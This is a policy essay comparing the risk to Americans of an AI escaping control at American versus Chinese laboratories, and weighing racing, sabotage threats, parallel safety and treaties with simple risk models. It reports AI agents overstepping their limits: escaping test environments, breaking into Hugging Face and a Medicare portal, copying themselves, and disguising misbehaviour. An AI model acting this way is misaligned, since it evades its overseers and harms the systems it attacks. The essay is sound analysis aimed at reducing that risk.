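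But the reply doesn't show that a loss of control is worse than Chinese dominance. To compare them, one would need to know how likely each is and how much harm it would do. Loss of control is the greater danger if

$$p_L \times H_L > p_D \times H_D$$

where $p_L$ and $p_D$ are the chances of loss of control and of Chinese dominance, and $H_L$ and $H_D$ are the harms. Somebody who thinks loss of control would be ten times as bad should still fear the two equally if Chinese dominance is ten times as likely.

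Nobody has good figures for either probability. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Many experts would put it much lower. Cruz and Johnson gave no estimate of how likely China is to dominate.

Even if Chinese dominance is the greater danger, Americans still need to know which country's accidents to worry about. A country could be more likely to lose control of an AI because its laboratories are further ahead or less careful. The equal-danger claim concerns the harm an escape would do, which could also be greater if Americans heard about it late or had no legal power over the developer.

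### Who will build a dangerous system first?

American laboratories lead, so they will probably be the first to build a system that could do serious harm if it escaped, but their lead is short. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag about four months behind the frontier, and AISI puts Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. Cruz's figure of six months fits these estimates. In 2025 Alexander thought the United States had about ten times China's computing power, giving it a lead of one to two years. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap in the summer of 2026.

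A simple model shows what a short lead is worth. Suppose that there are equal numbers of American and Chinese laboratories, and that every laboratory with a dangerous system has the same small chance of losing control of it each month. Chinese laboratories build such systems $L$ months after American ones do. After $T$ months, the expected share of escapes that come from American laboratories is

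$$S = \frac{T}{T + c\,(T - L)}$$

where $c$ is how many times likelier a Chinese laboratory is to lose control in any given month. If Chinese laboratories are just as careful as American ones ($c = 1$) and six months behind, two thirds of the escapes in the first year would be American. Over three years the share would fall to about 55 percent.

If Chinese laboratories were twice as likely as American ones to lose control, American laboratories would still account for half of the escapes in the first year, but only about 38 percent over three years. As time passes, the American lead therefore affects these shares less and differences in carefulness affect them more. The figures rest on invented assumptions. American laboratories probably run many more agents than Chinese ones because they have more chips, which would raise the American share.

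The published figures for the lag also cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI used an unreleased model in the July hacking test, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how far apart the best internal models are.

The American lead could also make an escape from an American laboratory more harmful. If a Chinese system escaped while it was six months behind the frontier, American defenders could use stronger models to find and repair the weaknesses it was likely to exploit. If the escaped system came from the leading American laboratory, defenders might have no stronger model to use. The advantage over a weaker system also depends on companies letting defenders use their best models, and safeguards stopped Hugging Face from using them in July.

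### What Chinese rules require

Cruz was wrong if he meant that Chinese developers face no limits, but most of the limits address problems other than loss of control. According to Sheehan, China has introduced the world's most extensive AI regulations over the past four years, including mandatory registration and testing of models. The early rules mainly aimed to control information. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, includes guidance on how models should answer questions about the country's political system and history. Training a model to refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre does not make it easier to switch off. The standard's successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

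Chinese officials have written about loss of control since at least 2024. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a safety framework from September 2024, whose drafters couldn't rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. In the 2025 version, they added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) also describes growing concern about loss of control in that version.

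The framework is guidance, and regulators were slow to turn it into law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, reported that a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements and that new guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned the risks of frontier models only briefly.

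In May 2026, CNA reports, three Chinese agencies identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents and required developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, urged particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the Cyberspace Administration has recently required security testing, ways of tracing models, and safeguards against loss of control.

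In October two Chinese ministries proposed banning the export of AI that often succeeds at escaping test environments and copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The ban wouldn't stop a company from building such a system and losing control of it in China. But Chinese companies must already register planned exports of the technologies on the draft list, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that the government requires this to gather better information before deciding what to license.

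It is less clear whether the Chinese government could tell if a laboratory obeyed the rules on loss of control. Lee and Hedlin point out that China has no central agency that specializes in AI safety, so several ministries share the job, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal records. The government is developing a benchmark for testing models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as addressing concerns such as data leaks and made-up answers.

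### What American rules require

No federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress, according to Lee and Hedlin. In September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House promising to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines for reporting them and doesn't require companies to tell a regulator. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report incidents, but it has no power to enforce them.

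Some states have gone further. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Astral Codex Ten summarizes them, make the largest developers publish a safety policy, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, and tell the government about dangerous results. RAISE takes effect in January 2027. California's law, already in force, requires companies to report a loss of control over a frontier model if it kills or injures someone, and to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal hurt nobody, so the law probably would not have required a report of either.

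The federal government does little testing of its own. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AISI has nearly $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. CAISSI's budget would come to about $250,000 for each American model. In August 2026 the administration began a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, but Axadle reports that the review's scope is unclear.

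As written, Chinese law requires more of developers than American federal law does, which counts against the common assumption that only China is careless. But Chinese laboratories aren't necessarily better at keeping systems under control, because officials who can't inspect a company's records may not know whether its precautions work.

### What the companies publish

American companies generally disclose more about safety than Chinese ones. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia's finding that only five of China's ten leading model developers had published any safety test results with a release in the past year. The others may have tested their models without publishing the results, since the Chinese government requires some testing, but outsiders can't check unpublished tests.

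Independent ratings show the same pattern, though American companies also differ widely from one another. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, graded eight companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or a D-, but the American companies Meta and xAI also got a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is more capable than people. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they partly measure openness. Seven months after OpenAI received one of the top grades, its agents broke into Hugging Face.

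Chinese researchers published about 60 percent more papers a month on frontier model safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to Thorbecke. Some study the problems that caused trouble at OpenAI. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes Chinese papers on agents that put finishing a task before safety and disguise their misbehaviour as legitimate. But Sheehan thinks technical research on frontier safety is much more firmly established in the United States.

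Companies in both countries are trying new precautions. Z.ai and Concordia have proposed sorting models into three groups. Developers could publish the safest models in full, release riskier ones in stages, and hold back the most dangerous until someone had reviewed them. Lee and Hedlin suggest this system as a possible template. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. CNA notes that China has not proposed anything similar.

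Claims that the United States or China is safer rest mostly on rules and publications, which don't measure how often a laboratory nearly loses control. The most useful figure would be the number of times agents got past their limits, divided by the number of agents the laboratory ran. OpenAI has disclosed enough to estimate this roughly for one test, but no Chinese company seems to have published anything comparable.

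### How soon would Americans find out?

Americans would probably learn of an escape from an American laboratory sooner than of one from a Chinese laboratory, but perhaps not much sooner, given how long OpenAI took to disclose its agents' break-ins. Without a federal reporting requirement, the U.S. government may learn of an American accident only when the company decides to disclose it.

Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours. Beijing might therefore learn of some accidents faster than Washington would learn of similar ones at home. But the Chinese government would then have to decide whether to warn anyone else, and its handling of SARS suggests that it might not. A company also might not treat a break-in on a foreign computer as an incident it had to report in China.

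People outside the government matter too. American employees have spoken publicly about the risks, OpenAI let METR examine the July attack, and the Australian parliament published emails about the Medicare breach. Chinese laboratories have offered outsiders fewer such opportunities. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of an AISI test environment, researchers disclosed it, and Moonshot didn't respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to CNA.

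Researchers outside China can study Kimi K3 because its weights are public. Chinese developers' preference for open-weight models gives Americans some warning of what the next Chinese system might do. The weights of leading American models, by contrast, are secret. The proposed export ban could reduce this warning if it stopped Chinese developers from releasing the models most capable of escaping abroad. The Straits Times reports that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and offers easier licensing for open-source AI, so the ban's effect would depend largely on how officials apply it.

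An earlier warning would do little against a system that spread as fast as the copies in the experiment by Air and colleagues. It would help much more if an agent had hidden a back door in common software but had not yet used it. China's secrecy would therefore mainly worsen the slower kinds of harm.

### Whom could Washington order to stop?

The US government has power over American developers. According to RedState, in June 2026 it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds, and Anthropic then cut off all its customers. Republic World's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!* quotes Trump's claim that Washington has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The June episode partly supports him, since it shows that officials can make a company restrict the use of its models. But it doesn't show that they could make a company stop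 an escaped system, or that they would learn of the escape in time.

Trump also said that Americans would always have something to stop a dangerous robot, according to El Destape. That is most plausible for a robot running in the United States. Vermeer found no reliable tool that the US government could use alone against a system that had spread around the world, and American officials couldn't order anyone in Hangzhou to turn off a machine.

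The Chinese government could order a laboratory to shut a system down, and the laboratory would probably obey at least as quickly as an American one would. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while regulators finished their rules, and Lee and Hedlin report that officials have recently visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of their most advanced models. But Americans would need Beijing to give the order. CNA reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has described Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. An official who thinks that way might suspect that an American request to turn off a Chinese model was an attempt to disarm China.

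Open-weight models complicate the question of legal power, because the people who trained a system may not be the ones running it. Suppose a company in Ohio lost control of an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model. American police could go to the company, and an American judge could order it to shut down its computers. The Chinese developer would have no way to turn the agent off and might know little about how the company had changed the model. Here the laboratory's nationality would matter less than where the model was running.

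### Is the danger equal?

The equal-danger claim is false if it means that the same system would do the same harm wherever it escaped. If identical systems escaped in San Francisco and Hangzhou, Americans would probably hear sooner about the one in San Francisco, and American officials could give orders to its makers. The escape in Hangzhou would also carry a greater risk of war. These differences would matter most while the system was still attacking from its laboratory's own servers.

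The systems might not be identical, however. American laboratories are ahead, so the first very dangerous system to escape is more likely to be American, and American defenders may have no stronger model to use against it. American companies also face fewer national rules than Chinese companies, although they publish more and employ more people with safety research experience. It is therefore hard to defend the belief that Chinese accidents are the main danger, especially after the break-ins of 2026.

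Nobody has measured whether an escaped system would keep any loyalty to the country that trained it. If Cruz is right that a country's values get into its AI, a Chinese system might treat Americans worse than an American one would. But the values Chinese rules demand mostly concern what a model may say about politics, and they don't obviously make it more likely to attack a hospital. MeriTalk also quotes Casar as saying that Chinese models "get trained on American models", which would make the two countries' systems more alike. Neither man cited evidence about how an escaped system would behave.

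Americans would probably find it harder to stop an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, but an escape from an American one is probably more likely in the near future. Nobody can say which effect is larger without knowing how often laboratories in each country nearly lose control and how capable their unreleased models are.

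## If the danger is shared, should the United States slow down, race or cooperate?

People who agree that a loss of control anywhere would endanger Americans still recommend opposite policies. Some want stricter rules for American laboratories, some want talks with Beijing, and others want to win the race or threaten Chinese projects with sabotage. Much of the disagreement is about what a policy can change: the chance that an American laboratory loses control, the chance that a Chinese one does, or the chance that the harm reaches Americans.

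### Adding up two countries' risks

Let $p_1$ be the chance that an American developer loses control of a dangerous system over some period, such as ten years, and let $q_1$ be the chance that the harm then reaches Americans. Let $p_2$ and $q_2$ be the same chances for a Chinese developer. If failures in the two countries are independent, the chance that at least one of them harms Americans is

$$R = 1 - (1 - p_1 q_1)(1 - p_2 q_2)$$

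To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose each country has a 10 percent chance of losing control and the harm always reaches Americans ($q_1 = q_2 = 1$). American risk is then 19 percent. If the United States cuts its own chance to 2 percent and China does nothing, the risk falls to 11.8 percent. If both countries cut theirs to 2 percent, it falls to 4.0 percent. In this example, the United States acting alone achieves almost half the reduction in risk that both countries would achieve together.

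Better defences would help too. If harm from a Chinese escape reached Americans only half the time ($q_2 = 0.5$), the risk would fall from the original 19 percent to 14.5 percent. Most defences would also work against American systems. Halving both $q_1$ and $q_2$ would reduce the risk to about 9.8 percent, lower than the 11.8 percent that would result from making American laboratories much safer without improving defences.

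The two countries' failures may not be independent, because their laboratories build models in similar ways and could make the same mistake. Correlation would lower the total risk, to 10 percent instead of 19 if American and Chinese developers always lost control together. But it would also make American caution less effective. If the United States cut its chance to 2 percent and those failures still coincided with Chinese ones, Americans would face the same 10 percent as before. A method that fixed the shared mistake would reduce the risk far more if both countries used it.

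### When racing could pay

Racing probably makes American laboratories less careful, because they have less time. It could still lower the total risk if an American lead stopped China from building a dangerous system at all. Suppose each country has a 10 percent chance of losing control, and racing raises the American chance to 15 percent but has a 50 percent chance of preventing the Chinese system. The total risk is then $1 - 0.85 \times 0.95$, or 19.25 percent, about the same as the 19 percent from doing nothing.

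The case for racing is stronger if Chinese laboratories are much more careless than American ones. The table compares four policies, again on the assumption that harm from a loss of control always reaches Americans.

| Policy | Risk to Americans if the Chinese chance of losing control is 10% | Risk if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country changes | 19.0% | 46.0% |
| The United States alone cuts its chance to 2% | 11.8% | 41.2% |
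| The United States races | 19.3% | 32.0% |
| Both countries cut their chance to 2% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

With these numbers, racing does better than American caution alone once the Chinese chance of losing control passes about 23 percent. So someone can accept the whole shared-vulnerability argument and still reasonably want to race if they think Chinese laboratories are dangerously careless and won't change. The published evidence on the two countries' laboratories doesn't show a gap that large.

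Forestalling is the hardest part to believe, because an American lead doesn't by itself stop developers in Hangzhou from training a model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 that the United States could stay well ahead, use part of its lead to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China doesn't start a war in response to the American breakthrough, and then either accepts the American terms or can be disarmed with bearable losses. They also doubt that an administration aiming for "global AI dominance" would choose to use its lead for safety.

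American racing might also make China hurry. If China's chance of losing control also rose to 15 percent, the risk in the racing example would be about 21.4 percent. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race was constructed almost entirely by people associated with the United States. A government could hide its ambitions, but if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American racing would draw China into a competition it had not yet joined.

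The formula leaves out a powerful AI that obeys the Chinese government, which is what many supporters of racing fear most. Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing, but they include this fear in an example in *The Manhattan Trap*. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance that it will lose control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead and then either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that cares only about its own survival, and considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, will build.

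This example assumes that building first removes the Chinese risk completely. If it only halved that risk, the United States would face a 19 percent risk ($1 - 0.9 \times 0.9$) by building first and a 20 percent risk by waiting. A slightly higher estimate of the chance that the United States loses control of its own AI would then make waiting safer.

### Is safety only as good as the least careful country's?

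Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. People usually assume that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that this is often wrong. He imagined an island where each resident builds the stretch of dike along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the island is only as safe as its least careful resident makes it. This is the weakest-link rule, in which the amount available is the smallest individual contribution:

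$$X = \min_i x_i$$

In its most extreme form, the dependence claim is that AI safety works like a dike, which protects no better than its lowest point. If that were right, cutting the American chance of losing control from 10 to 2 percent would make Americans no safer while the Chinese chance stayed at 10 percent. Rendall and colleagues come fairly close to this view when they warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

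AI doesn't fit the rule well. In the formula, total safety is the product of the two countries' safety, so an improvement in either country helps. When both risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum, so cutting a point from the American risk helps almost as much as cutting one from the Chinese risk. If the chance of losing control is 2 percent in the United States and 10 percent in China, cutting the Chinese chance by one percentage point would lower the total risk to Americans by 0.98 of a point, and cutting the American chance by one point would lower it by 0.90.

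The weakest-link rule is exact only if the two countries' failures always coincide. It is a good approximation when one country is much more careless than the other, as with the table's 41.2 percent, nearly all of which comes from China. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) describes a milder category, "weaker-link" goods, in which the smallest contribution matters more than the others but does not alone determine the outcome. AI safety belongs in this category, though at low levels of risk the combined risk is close to the sum of the two countries' risks.

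Safety research may follow the opposite rule, which Hirshleifer called best-shot. Under this rule, the largest single contribution determines how much everyone gets, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. If one laboratory found a reliable way to keep AI systems under control and published it, every other laboratory could use it. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries therefore have a reason to do safety research even without an agreement.

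The difference affects how people behave. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that participants left the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This is presumably because a resident who neglects the dike floods their own house, whereas a battery crew can hope that somebody else will hit the missile. The result suggests that the United States shouldn't count on others to do the research on controlling AI. The comparison isn't perfect, since companies also want controllable systems to sell, and a published method protects nobody until other laboratories take on the burden of using it.

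### Why countries that share the danger might race anyway

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

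A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each win that it takes from a rival is worth $se$ to it. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and now runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster in those cases. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

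$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The chance of disaster with $n$ teams and enmity $e$ is $1 - \mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. If $\mu = 1$, dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in ability. With complete enmity ($e = 1$), the chance of disaster is then 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If enmity falls by half, the chance for two teams drops to zero.

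The model assumes that a disaster would harm every team equally. The teams know this but cut corners on safety anyway. So persuading Washington and Beijing that they share the danger might change little if each still thought the other's success would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which the teams can't make agreements or learn from a small accident before a large one. Real laboratories have had small accidents, and some paused afterwards. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A long delay does, but isolating a hacking test properly hardly slows a team at all.

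More openness between the two countries could increase the danger. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if both teams know exactly how capable the other is, because the leading team takes more risks when its rival is close behind. But this result is only about sharing information on capabilities. The model doesn't include a team learning that its rival is being careful.

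*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws an even bleaker conclusion. If a country is just as likely to suffer a total loss whether it deploys a system or waits for its rival to do so, waiting gives it no protection, while moving first gives it some chance of being in control. The equal danger then becomes a reason to race. In the paper's model, a higher shared risk widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

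The conclusion follows only if waiting has no effect on the risk. In the two-country formula, waiting lowers the risk because each country's system adds its own danger. If the United States holds back, the risk falls from 19 to 11.8 percent even when China deploys. The paper proposes sharing the winner's prize, which removes the reason to race, much as lower enmity does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

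Companies face the same problem inside a single country. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, a developer that slows down for safety bears the cost itself while society at large gets the benefit. Congress could solve this among American companies by binding all of them, which is the best economic argument for domestic rules. But no government can bind companies in both countries, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures if others don't seem to be adopting comparable ones.

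### What is winning alone worth?

Katzke and Futerman think that the two governments' situation is less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma. They call it a trust dilemma. Each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the paper's table gives the 2 to the country that held back, but the argument only makes sense the other way round.)

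Let $x$ be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth $10x$ on average, and racing is worth $2x + (1 - x)$, or $1 + x$. Holding back is better whenever $x$ is greater than $1/9$. With these payoffs, a government that thought there was only a 12 percent chance of China holding back should still hold back itself. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections don't have to be perfect, because each side needs only enough confidence in the other's restraint to stay above the threshold.

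But this result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a government would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would race no matter how much it trusted the other.

Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they accept, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The system would also have to improve extremely fast to outrun every other country's, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the developers did control it, whoever was in charge could probably overthrow their own government and end the American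 democracy that the race was meant to protect.

This is an effective reply to someone who holds both assumptions. It is much weaker against someone who expects AI to improve gradually and wants the United States to keep a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman acknowledge is the more common view in American politics. They say keeping such a lead need not involve a race to superintelligence, although the same companies are pursuing both.

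Their second assumption is also doubtful. President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and a leader who believes that would put the value of winning alone far above 2. The shared-vulnerability argument could help by persuading leaders that victory might not be worth having, but it would have to persuade leaders in both countries. If Beijing came to fear a loss of control while Washington still thought winning worthwhile, Washington would keep racing and Beijing would have less reason to trust it.

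### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the shared danger to justify threats of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that a country rushing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may lose control, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, and if every major power expects this, none will rush. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

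The threats would range from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Limits on chip exports rest on the same premise.

Barnett and Scher point out how much has to go right. Each country must be able to see what the other's laboratories are doing and to damage them. The laboratories' security would have to be good enough to keep models away from terrorists but poor enough to let a rival government in. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that if laboratories became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think it might do so if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

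Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered their critics partly by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. On this view, governments will threaten to attack rival AI projects anyway, and the useful question is how to keep those threats stable. That is plausible for an open bid for dominance, but it doesn't help much with accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a routine test, and no foreign government would have seen a reason to bomb such a test. A laboratory that feared sabotage would also have more reason to hide an AI's escape, because admitting it might provoke an attack.

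Suppose, again with invented figures, that threats of sabotage made both countries so cautious that each had only a 2 percent chance of losing control, but also created a 10 percent chance of a war as bad for Americans as an escaped system. The total risk would be about 13.6 percent, which is better than 19 percent but worse than the 11.8 percent the United States could achieve by making its own laboratories safer. Barnett and Scher reach a similar conclusion. In a world of sabotage threats, they rate the risk of losing control as medium and the risk of war as high. They rate both risks as high for an American project to dominate AI and both as low for an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and they already favoured a halt.

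### Safety in parallel or a binding treaty?

Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead, in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake. The two governments would also tell each other about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. He suggests that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

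The plan doesn't require trust. Sheehan expects that American officials will be able to tell whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk by questioning them about it. Evidence that they have wouldn't prove that China will act, but it would make it harder to assume that China is completely reckless. This sort of information is missing from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and it could reduce the pressure to race without telling either side how far ahead the other is.

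In the formula, safety in parallel can lower both countries' chances of losing control without a treaty. If it cut each country's chance from 10 to 8 percent, American risk would fall from 19 to 15.4 percent. A treaty that cut each chance to 2 percent would lower American risk to 4.0 percent. If the United States had to choose, it should gamble on the treaty only if it thought the chance of success was above about 24 percent. But it can pursue both, and officials who had spent a year comparing tests would know much better what a treaty could require.

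The main weakness of the parallel approach is that each government counts only the harm to its own country. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that its two players both deploy too early, even when they fully account for their own losses, because the total harm from a shared catastrophe is twice what either counts. Self-interest is probably enough to make governments insist on easy precautions, such as stopping a test when an alarm goes off. It is much less likely to make either country delay its best model for a year. Whether the parallel approach is enough therefore depends on how much a country must give up to keep a very capable system under control, which nobody knows yet.

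A treaty could require the expensive precautions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and an international network of government safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Inspectors can measure computation fairly easily because it needs large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers.

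The details of a pause are far from settled. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds between $10^{21}$ and $10^{25}$ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A pause would also depend on auditors' tests, which can reveal some dangers but can't certify that a model is safe, because nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability or every situation in which it might matter.

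Experts also disagree about whether an agreement could be verified. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country couldn't easily hide the enormous data centres that superintelligence would need. They also expect such a project to look different from ordinary commercial AI, so inspectors could check it without seeing much else. That difference seems doubtful, because the leading laboratories develop their research models and the products they sell in much the same way. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors of large data centres would miss. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would leave some developers out.

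Sheehan opposes trading chips for safety promises because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession to a rival will work on it half-heartedly. This is a good reason not to trade anything for vague promises, but a weaker objection to a deal that inspectors can check. China may want something in return for admitting the inspectors.

On balance, the United States has good reason to start with safety in parallel, because the gains don't depend on a treaty and most of the precautions would be worth taking even if China did nothing. Sheehan admits that this may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They could adapt much faster if they had already built the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose. Even people who doubt that AI will escape control might want it for other emergencies.

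## Have Washington and Beijing acted as if the danger were shared?

They have in part. Since 2024, the two governments have agreed that people must control nuclear decisions, that officials should talk about AI, and that each side should warn the other about serious AI incidents. None of these agreements limits what an American or Chinese laboratory may build, and each government still treats the other's AI as a threat.

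### From Lima to Beijing

Washington and Beijing took their first joint step in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Speakers on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, Trump had not rescinded the agreement.

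Both sides probably gave up little by making the promise. Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control in Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people in his field asked why they should take up AI when they had so many other problems. The promise would also be hard to check, because outsiders can't see how far a commander relies on software. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the promise an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear systems.

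Official talks about AI more generally had already lapsed. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the two governments held one round in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. They also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

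The restart was slow. Around the time of the summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Officials were supposed to meet about AI before Xi visited Washington in September. A week before the visit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the meeting now looked very unlikely. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* that a lack of guardrails probably suited both leaders.

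### What Chinese leaders say they fear

In July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety. He called for laws, early warning and emergency response, and wanted AI to remain "always under human control". Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that Xi named technological loss of control as a risk that month, and that the subject was appearing more often in official documents.

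In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. An unnamed American official told a newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi Jinping's government. If so, Chinese leaders have a strong reason to keep Chinese AI under control whatever Americans do.

But that doesn't mean they want an agreement. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security accepted that the party would hate an uncontrollable AI, but thought it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing saw a need for a negotiated solution, especially while it believed China was behind. Chen also wrote that AI now plays a key role in war, and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Chinese leaders therefore have reason to fear falling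 behind as well as losing control.

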